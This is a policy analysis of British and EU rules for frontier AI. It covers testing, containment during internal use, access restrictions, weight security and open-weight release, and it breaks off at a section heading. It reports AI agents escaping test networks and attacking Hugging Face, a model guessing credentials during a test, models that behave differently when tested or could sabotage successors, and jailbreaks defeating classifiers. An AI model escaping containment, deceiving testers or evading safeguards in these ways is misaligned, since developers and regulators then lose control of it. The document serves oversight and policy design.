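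### Objections and replies

Critics of compulsory evidence can fairly say that the science is not ready. Even AISI did not foresee the Zero Energy results. A poor score may mean only that the testers lacked skill or time, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A law that treated a passed test as proof of safety could make people overconfident.

But providers already release models on the strength of these same tests. Abandoning compulsory evidence would not improve the tests, and it would leave providers, who have the most to gain, to interpret the results. A law could require the evidence and an honest account of its limits without setting a pass mark for any one benchmark. In the expert survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62 and 87 per cent of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that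 third-party audits before deployment would reduce systemic risk, and 98 per cent thought such audits technically feasible. These opinions predate the incidents of 2026, and a feasible audit can still miss problems.

Legislators would also have to decide what must be tested. eWeek points out that a rule might cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. Testing the model alone would have missed much of what went wrong in 2026. The Code requires testers to match the tools and software that the provider expects customers to use.

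Delay is a more practical worry. Four weeks of testing is a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks, and it also keeps improvements from people who would use them well, including those defending networks against attack. Narayan told MPs that Britain could not stop highly capable models from China, many of them free to download. On that view, compulsory testing would slow the companies that comply without restraining the others.

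Some of this delay is avoidable. Evaluators can prepare their tests while a model is still in training, and a model no more capable than its predecessor could go through a shorter process, as it can in the EU. The existing system can leave testers too little time. At the July hearing, the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was compressed, and that it had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the Business and Trade Committee more detail. Even so, a legal minimum for testing would give testers a rule to cite when a company wants to launch next week. The argument about Chinese models is a good reason to prepare for models that no British law can stop, but it does little to justify exempting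 companies that sell directly to British customers.

Narayan argued more broadly that the voluntary system already delivered the outcome he wanted, and that no country outside the United States used a statute to obtain models before release. He was right to ask for evidence that a different mechanism would do better. But the voluntary system ran into trouble within three months, when British testers stopped receiving new American models.

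The cost of requiring evidence depends largely on how many companies the law covers. The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Large providers can afford a few weeks of testing. A smaller company that exceeds the compute threshold might struggle, though the Code lets small and medium-sized firms simplify their reports. Some developers accept the principle of compulsory evidence anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published principles for AI legislation in November that include risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK.

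Regulators also have to pay for expert staff, since a long technical report is useful only if someone competent reads it. In the same statement, the Code's drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to copy AISI's recruitment methods, which include higher pay and approaching candidates directly. They also recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year interval looks slow, given that AISI's hardest test lasted less than a year.

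Someone also has to pay the external evaluators. The Code requires them to have no financial dependence on the provider, whereas Anthropic's draft American bill would let a company pay its evaluators if the payment did not affect their independence. A single fee is probably harmless, but an evaluator that earns most of its income from two or three AI companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, much as auditors do with the firms they audit. A British regulator could avoid this by charging providers a levy and choosing the evaluators itself.

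## Containing models during testing and internal use

A model can cause harm long before its developer decides whether to release it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Rules tied to release come too late to prevent such harm, and they do not cover models that only the developer's own staff use, sometimes for months.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, cites METR's estimate that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

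The version that staff use may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often remove safeguards for in-house research. Companies may also let the model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. An employee could misuse such a model, or the model could act on its own. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model that helps to train its successor could sabotage it in ways that staff would struggle to detect. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) concluded that governance of internal use appeared to be absent.

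Lawmakers have a reason not to regulate models during testing and internal use. Nobody can learn whether a model is dangerous without running it, and heavy duties on every experiment would discourage those that find problems. The AI Act excludes some research and testing from its scope, and lawyers disagree about whether those exclusions cover the escapes of 2026.

### The dispute over the AI Act

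Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use to a customer or for the provider's own use in the EU. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

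Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts in October about whether the Act covers escaped models. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks nobody envisaged agents escaping during tests when the law was written. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment when a product enters the market or someone starts using it.

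The argument that the Act covers testing and internal use starts with Article 55, which requires upper-tier providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. Freshfields notes that the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout a model's life. Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, that life begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training. Signatories to the Code of Practice have also promised to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

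These provisions are easier to reconcile than the public argument suggests. A company takes on the duties by putting a model on the market, but they also cover how it developed that model. A provider planning a September launch can't leave its risk assessment until September. This reading has a gap, though. A company that neither releases a model nor puts a system containing it into service never becomes the model's provider under the Act, so the duties never apply.

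A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that "we won't enforce in the testing phase," but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Punto Informatico says this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal battles with the companies.

The comparison is intuitive but hard to find in the Act's text. An escaped agent may well affect the market, but the Act's test is whether a company supplied it there. Putting a system into service also means supplying it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The official's position is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement to Soares that the duties run from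 the start of pre-training until the model's retirement. If so, the Commission need not wait for an escape.

The Commission might have a stronger argument under another sentence in Article 2(8), which provides that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It could argue that a test with a live internet connection counts as such testing. But the Act defines testing in real-world conditions as taking place outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and both OpenAI and Anthropic meant their tests to stay inside one.

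Gori points out that under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether that should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. The second approach seems fairer because it would distinguish a company that took sensible precautions from one that resumed a test after finding agents in control of its software store. The courts may eventually have to decide. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal cases that month.

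### Three situations under the Act

The legal position on testing depends on whether the company has released the model and whether its staff already use it for work. Much of the disagreement comes from ignoring these differences.

| Situation | Case for coverage | Case against | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model under test | A company planning a release must assess risks from development | Article 2(8) excludes testing before release | OpenAI's internal research model |
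| Released model under further test | The exclusion covers only testing before release | The tested version had weaker safeguards than the one on sale | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Unreleased model that staff already use | The company has put a system into service for its own use | The recitals exempt some purely internal processes | Mythos Preview before April 2026 |

The Commission's case for applying the Act to internal testing is strongest when the model is already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, was a commercial model. OpenAI could argue that it never sold the version with reduced safeguards, but the Commission's guidelines treat all of a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The Act also requires providers to attack their own upper-tier models to find weaknesses, and it would be strange if the Act did not cover those attacks.

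The research model is a much harder case. If OpenAI had planned to sell it, the Commission could ask how the company had assessed the risks of developing it. OpenAI says it had no such plan, and it might also claim the exclusion for scientific research.

Pistillo reads that exclusion narrowly, as covering only models whose sole purpose is research. A recital contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. To separate the two, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive, to study deception, would probably qualify, but a model that helps a company improve its next product would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research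 on an enormous scale, and what starts as pure research can end up in a product. Outsiders know too little about the purpose of OpenAI's model to say whether the exclusion covers it.

Pistillo argues that the model duties could apply to an unreleased model in everyday internal use. Suppose an American company builds a new model into a coding agent and gives the agent to staff in its Dublin office. The company has arguably put the agent into service for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, so the model duties would apply.

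The best objection comes from the same recital, which exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This would exempt a model that books meeting rooms, but a model that writes much of the code for the company's products is harder to describe as inessential. A company that kept both the model and its output in California might also avoid the Act altogether. Pistillo still regards the Act's application to internal use as an open question. The EU could settle it by amending the Act so that, for companies that sell models in the EU, the duties begin when staff anywhere first use an upper-tier model.

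### The UK committee's fourth gap

Britain has no such dispute because it has no comparable law. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants everyone in the supply chain to carry out checks when designing and developing AI as well as when deploying it, with duties that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk.

The fourth gap listed by the Commons business committee is weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment. This gap is more closely related to the events of 2026. According to SCL, the committee's proposed regulator could pause such work before there is a product.

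Other proposals address only part of this gap. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Alex Sobel's bill would monitor and restrict "precursors" to superintelligence, which are resources or inputs that companies could use to develop it. That could affect training, but an ordinary hacking test on a badly configured network might have nothing to do with superintelligence. Burnham has focused on AI that builds its own successors with little or no human involvement, which 10 Downing Street described as a "tipping point". He wants other governments to endorse the ability to step in, but that would be of little use if it began only when a product went on sale, because this work would take place inside companies before any release.

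### What containment would require

A British law would have to specify which controls are adequate, and the Commission will have to decide the same thing if it enforces Article 55 during model development. The incidents provide some evidence about which controls work.

The first step is to isolate the test environment. Before each run, staff can check the isolation by trying to reach an outside address from inside. This check would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through a flaw in a software store they were allowed to use. A containment rule therefore has to cover every shared service that an agent can reach, and to apply to routine training as well as hacking tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office, in its first information requests to advanced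 providers, asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Isolation also makes a test less realistic. On AISI's Zero Energy network, for example, agents could not download tools. Testers can partly address this by copying the tools into the environment beforehand. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might require limits on internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems. That seems more workable than a permanent ban, because many agents are designed to use the internet.

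Written instructions are a much weaker barrier than network blocks. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. If a tester wants certain systems to be off limits, the network should block the model's access to them.

Limits on credentials mainly reduce the damage after something else has failed. An agent should have only the passwords and permissions it needs for its task, and they should expire when the task ends. These limits might have kept OpenAI's agents from getting administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems. They cannot stop an agent from finding other people's passwords, and according to Mondaq, OpenAI's models used publicly exposed credentials on other services. For internal use, deciding how much access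 to give a model is difficult because it needs some to be useful. A model that reviews code must be able to read it, but a rule could require a person's approval before the model changes its own monitoring or training.

A Commission official said in July that the incidents showed the importance of monitoring by developers, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Monitoring failed in different ways. AISI noticed its agents' behaviour late and Anthropic only in a later review, while OpenAI had an alert in time but let the test continue. OpenAI would have complied with a law that only required monitoring, so the law would also need to say which events staff must escalate and to whom. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report the results of control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to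 get around them.

Someone on duty must also be able to stop a run without permission from a manager whose deadline depends on it. AISI's staff stopped the run within an hour of the alert. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that companies already have some rules for stopping, including commitments to halt development when a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. But an agent tampering with a software store might not count as a new capability, so these commitments might not apply.

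The decision to restart tests deserves at least as much attention. OpenAI's agents reached the internet again a day after tests resumed in July. A sensible rule would require someone outside the project to confirm that the repair works before the agents run again. This would take some time, but companies can absorb delays. Dario Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). However, a company may find a delay it chooses easier to bear than one a regulator imposes.

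Outside testing firms need their own duties. The AI Act places its model duties on providers, so they don't cover a firm that only tests someone else's model. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular suggests that the provider and the tester should at least record who is responsible for the internet connection, and that both should check it. Either should be able to stop the run. The law could hold the provider liable for its contractor's mistakes, which would give the provider a strong reason to check. That would not work for AISI, which runs its own tests and is not a provider's contractor. A British regulator separate from AISI could inspect AISI's test environments as well as the companies', which is another argument for keeping the two bodies apart.

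These duties should not be so heavy that small testing firms leave the market, because a shortage of evaluators would let more providers use the EU Code's exception to external testing.

### Reports on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are more explicit than the EU's rules about models that only staff use. Delaney and colleagues explain that both laws require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. Kwon and Casper add that both laws do not define important terms, such as "extensively" using a model inside a company, and that neither provides for independent verification.

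The EU Code is less direct, but signatories must protect against insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's work. They must also describe how they have used a model to develop or evaluate other models, but this description goes in the Model Report, which is due around the time of release. For a model in internal use, the AI Office mainly has the provider's general safety framework to rely on.

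Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would have to explain why the model was safe to use, covering what it could do, whether it showed signs of a tendency to misbehave, and what opportunities its permissions gave it to do so. The same questions would apply to employees who might misuse the model. Tying the report to the start of use makes sense because quarterly reports can come too late. The first known escape attempt by an OpenAI model came in early May and the Hugging Face break-in about ten weeks later, so both could have fallen within one quarter.

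### Checking compliance safely

A regulator first has to know that an internal model exists, and it can't rely on customer complaints to learn about a model that only staff use. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which regulators need information to conduct oversight but can get it only through oversight. EU regulators can learn about internal models through the duty to notify large training runs and from employees. The Commission has launched a confidential whistleblower tool and regulators can interview staff during investigations, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. A British law would need something similar, such as a duty to notify the regulator when staff begin using a covered model.

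Inspection creates its own security risks. A detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief, and a regulator that held copies of several companies' weights would be a very attractive target. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that companies give regulators the details of insider-threat protections in a confidential annex and publish a summary of the risks from the model itself.

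Inspectors can do most containment checks without the weights leaving the company's premises. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Inspectors at an AI company could read the logs of randomly chosen past runs, watch staff try to reach an outside address from a test environment, or send a simulated alert and time the response. None of these checks involves running a dangerous model. The AI Office can also inspect remotely, but a remote connection to a sealed environment adds a possible way out, so site visits are better for the most sensitive systems.

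Visits alone would not be enough, because companies constantly modify their internal models and connect them to new tools. An environment that was secure in March may no longer be secure by June. The regulator would also need reliable logs of activity between visits and people able to interpret them. The AI Office added 38 staff in the summer of 2026, but they have to oversee the whole range of AI companies. Logs are also of little use if nobody examines them, and OpenAI began its wider search only after the Hugging Face break-in.

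## Controlling who can use a model or obtain its weights

Before letting outsiders use a model, a provider has to decide who can use it, what it will refuse to do, and whether anyone may download its weights. A provider that hosts the model on computers it controls can admit some customers and not others, filter their requests, and change its mind later. It gives up all of these options if it publishes the weights. Public debate often reduces these decisions to a choice between releasing a model and withholding it, which overlooks the restricted access that hosting allows.

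In 2026, Anthropic made different choices for models of very similar ability:

| Release | Who could use it | What limited dangerous requests | Could anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations | Mainly the choice of partners | No |
| Mythos 5, June | A small group of trusted partners | The choice of partners and a reduced set of safeguards | No |
| Fable 5, June | The public | Filters that sent risky requests to a weaker model | No |
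| A typical open-weight model | Anyone | Refusals trained into the model, which users can remove | Yes |

Anthropic's system card, its technical report on the June releases, describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. They therefore differed only in access and safeguards.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100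 million in usage credits.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, provided they met its security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

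A small group with access to Mythos can protect a much larger group without it. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits. But a hospital may also run software of its own that no Glasswing partner is checking.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known vulnerability in the core of Windows. If anyone could use such a model, organisations that take weeks to install updates would be in much more danger. This is a good reason to restrict access at first, particularly since Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

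The value of the restriction depends on how far Mythos was ahead of models that attackers could already use. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was about three months ahead of the same trend.

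Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

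The evidence therefore supports restricting exploit-writing more than it supports restricting flaw-finding. But a provider can't separate the two cleanly, because defenders also write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. In any case, the restriction could only delay wider access to these capabilities. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards.

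### Fable 5 and its filters

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later. The company had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready. The US government and AISI had helped test them in the weeks before the launch, but customers had very little warning that the company's public assessment would change.

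Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. They look for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they find one, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers strictly enough that they also catch many requests that are probably harmless, because a looser setting would let through more of the dangerous ones.

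The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the classifiers do not intervene in more than 95 per cent of sessions. The remainder can still include many legitimate users. If the classifiers intervened in 4 per cent of sessions and one session in 10,000 were malicious, they would interrupt 40,000 out of a million sessions, of which at most 100 could be malicious. Security staff outside Project Glasswing probably face many of the mistaken interruptions, since their legitimate work looks most like an attack. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that some legitimate security and scientific work would go to the weaker model.

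Attackers can try to bypass the filters with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent, and at least one of thirty attempts would succeed almost 90 per cent of the time. In practice, the provider of a hosted model can close the account of someone who keeps trying. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger than those of earlier models, and testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, by the end of June. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that testers will probably find one eventually.

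The company made that statement in response to an order it received on 12 June, three days after the launch. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

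The controls lasted until 30 June. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, customers lost access to Fable 5 over something they and any attackers could already do with other models. This is the company's account of its own product, although researchers at the US government's AI testing centre agreed that the model's safeguards were extremely strong.

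Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and *Fable's return and fallout* reports that within days some users complained of worse performance.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The criteria in its draft are how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A regulator would need a similar scale before deciding that a flaw in the filters justified withdrawing a model.

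By November, security teams and life scientists could apply to Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* offers approved organisations the latest version at $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. This helps it detect misuse but may deter banks or hospitals with confidential records. Anthropic is developing a system to monitor data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

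### How British and European organisations fared

Most British and European organisations had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, in large part because of US policy. According to CMS's *AI and cyber risk*, the 40 or so organisations with early access were mainly American, and the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely.

The difference is clearest among banks. JPMorganChase had access to the model from the start, and S&P Global reports that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon soon got access too, while eurozone banks still had none on 8 May. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to let British banks try the model but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration" (iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*).

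The June order made matters worse. Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials had signalled that Britain had no chance of an exemption. When the US government relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on 26 June, American organisations regained access first. Anthropic had begun to supply organisations abroad by mid-July, but Harriet Rees, an adviser to the UK finance ministry, said that very few banks in Britain had access and that most of those were the British operations of American lenders. Seers adds in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the big British banks did not know when they would get access.

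The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also waited months for access to Mythos. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving it access, but the two sides had to agree terms. One issue was how much access Anthropic would gain to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had been quicker to offer the European Commission access to one of its models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

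There is no public evidence that these delays led to a successful attack on a British or European bank. The banks could use other capable models, and they benefited from fixes to widely used software. But a bank in New York could search its own code with Mythos months before its competitor in London, and its earlier access had little to do with which bank would use the model more safely.

### Whether the law requires user checks

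Neither EU nor UK law has a general rule requiring providers to verify their customers or limit a dangerous model to selected users. Laws with other purposes do require some checks. Sanctions, for example, prohibit dealings with certain people, and the UK's Online Safety Act requires age checks on services that offer pornography, including AI-generated pornography. The law also doesn't entitle a bank or hospital to use a model that its provider is withholding.

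The AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to restrict access, because providers of models with systemic risk must reduce that risk. Under the Code of Practice, their safeguards must suit how they release the model and withstand attempts to bypass those safeguards, including jailbreaks and further training. The Code's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering requests and answers, giving access only to vetted users at first, and withholding the weights.

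A provider can choose among these measures. But if its assessment shows that filters alone leave an unacceptable risk, limiting the model to vetted users may be the only way to launch it. The Code can therefore indirectly require user checks for a particular model, although the provider makes the initial judgement.

In the UK, the provider decides who gets access. Rohit Dhawan, another adviser to the finance ministry, suggested that Britain could designate AI companies as critical suppliers to the financial sector, which would put them under the oversight of financial regulators. That might make the services banks already use more resilient, but it would not by itself require a company to check its users or admit a bank to a restricted programme.

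A reasonable argument for a common rule on verification is that, if each company sets its own standard, a criminal whom one provider rejects can apply to another. But checking everyone would require providers to collect a great deal of personal information from people who only want help with everyday tasks such as writing a letter, and independent security researchers might struggle to prove that they are legitimate. A narrower rule would require checks only when a provider lifts safeguards on dangerous functions. It would also need to cover stolen accounts, because someone else could use an approved company's password.

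Nationality is a poor substitute for this kind of check. It does not show whether someone intends to attack a power station, and the June order showed that restrictions based on nationality are hard to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality, so businesses that only buy access for their staff may also bear the burden.

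### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the checks on users or the filters. Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the underlying model, so a thief who copied that model would have something closer to Mythos 5. The model would still be trained to refuse some requests, but the thief could remove this behaviour with further training.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of upper-tier models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack. Under the Code of Practice, a provider must decide which attackers its security should withstand, and these must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers it expects. For a frontier model, those other attackers should surely include foreign intelligence services, although the Code does not name them.

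The Code's measures against outsiders include encrypting the weights, keeping a record of every device that stores them, and requiring more than a password for access. To guard against insiders, the provider should limit access to people who need it and run background checks on them. It should also have independent experts test its security. These duties last until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

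The security duties have an exception for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. But it also means that a company that publishes a strong model can relax its competitors' security duties.

Britain has no equivalent duty for AI developers. Hacking into a company to steal its weights is a crime, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require better security at data centres. But neither the criminal law nor the bill would require a developer to limit how many of its employees can copy a model.

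Providers' promises about security deserve some scepticism. Many technical staff at leading laboratories privately doubted that their employers could resist a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their models, according to an older report covered by The Decoder. Security may have improved since then, but the models have also become much more valuable to steal.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers. US lawmakers allege that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Providers can make this kind of copying harder by checking users and limiting suspicious patterns of requests, but not by encrypting the weights.

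### The EU rules for open-weight models

The AI Act gives some open-source models a partial exemption. Their providers do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. According to the Commission's guidelines, a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use does not qualify. Charging for the model also rules out the exemption. Some providers that advertise their models as open therefore have the same duties as providers of closed models.

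A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, so its provider has the same duties as the provider of a closed model. The Act doesn't prohibit the provider from publishing such a model, but requires the provider to justify the risk.

Publishing a model's weights safely is hard because most of the protections used for Fable 5 would not work on a downloaded model. Users can switch off any classifiers supplied with it, and the provider can't see their requests or close their accounts. The remaining options are to leave dangerous material out of the training data, to make the model harder to retrain for harmful purposes, or to offer a hosted version first and publish the weights later if it proves safe.

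### The arguments over open release

Britain's experience with Mythos is one of the better arguments for open models. A foreign government can't switch off a copy that a British bank has already downloaded, and the bank can run it without sending confidential data to the developer. Rees recommended building relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China to give Britain more options.

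Open release also lets researchers study a model without its developer's permission. *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, warned that restricting weights could slow research on safety and on how models work. Another benefit is competition. Yeni Şafak reports that US companies are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they perform competitively at much lower prices, and that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support.

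The wider economic benefits are harder to measure. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* found few studies of advanced open-weight models specifically. It cites an estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy, but that figure covers far more than AI.

The main argument for extra safeguards is that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that users can strip out some models' protections in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told one such Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered. The example shows that the model's refusals were gone, but not whether the answer would have worked.

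Supporters of open release reply that a model adds little risk if others with the same abilities are already available. This argument is reasonable for a model well behind the frontier, but it is less convincing when applied to one release after another, because each can seem to add little risk even when the total increase is large. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. If that gap persists, models with Mythos Preview's abilities could be available to download by spring 2027.

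The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases as the eighth of the ten gaps it identified. It is particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. SCL reports that the committee wants ministers to include cooperation on high-risk releases in their objectives for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

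Banning all open-weight models would be excessive, since most are nowhere near dangerous enough to justify it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights perhaps available only to verified users in future. A British law could follow this approach by requiring independent tests of a model after a serious attempt to remove its protections. If the model failed, its developer could still offer a hosted version with filters.

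Such a law would have little effect on a developer in China that published its weights on a foreign website. The power over vendors that ministers proposed in August could stop British electricity companies from using some of these models, and the US lawmakers have proposed a similar restriction for federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Such restrictions would reduce the danger from hidden flaws in the models, but an attacker could still download one and use it against the same companies.

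## Disclosing capabilities and risks

Most people whom a frontier model could harm will never test it, so they depend on what its provider discloses to them or to someone acting for them. Politicians use the word "transparency" for disclosure duties that have little in common. A regulator needs enough detail to check a safety claim. A software company that builds on a model wants to know how it will behave in a product, and the public mostly wants to know what could go wrong and whether anyone independent has checked. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) makes a similar division, proposing that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. EU law has separate disclosure rules for each audience, while British law has no general rule for any of them.

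### What the AI Office can see

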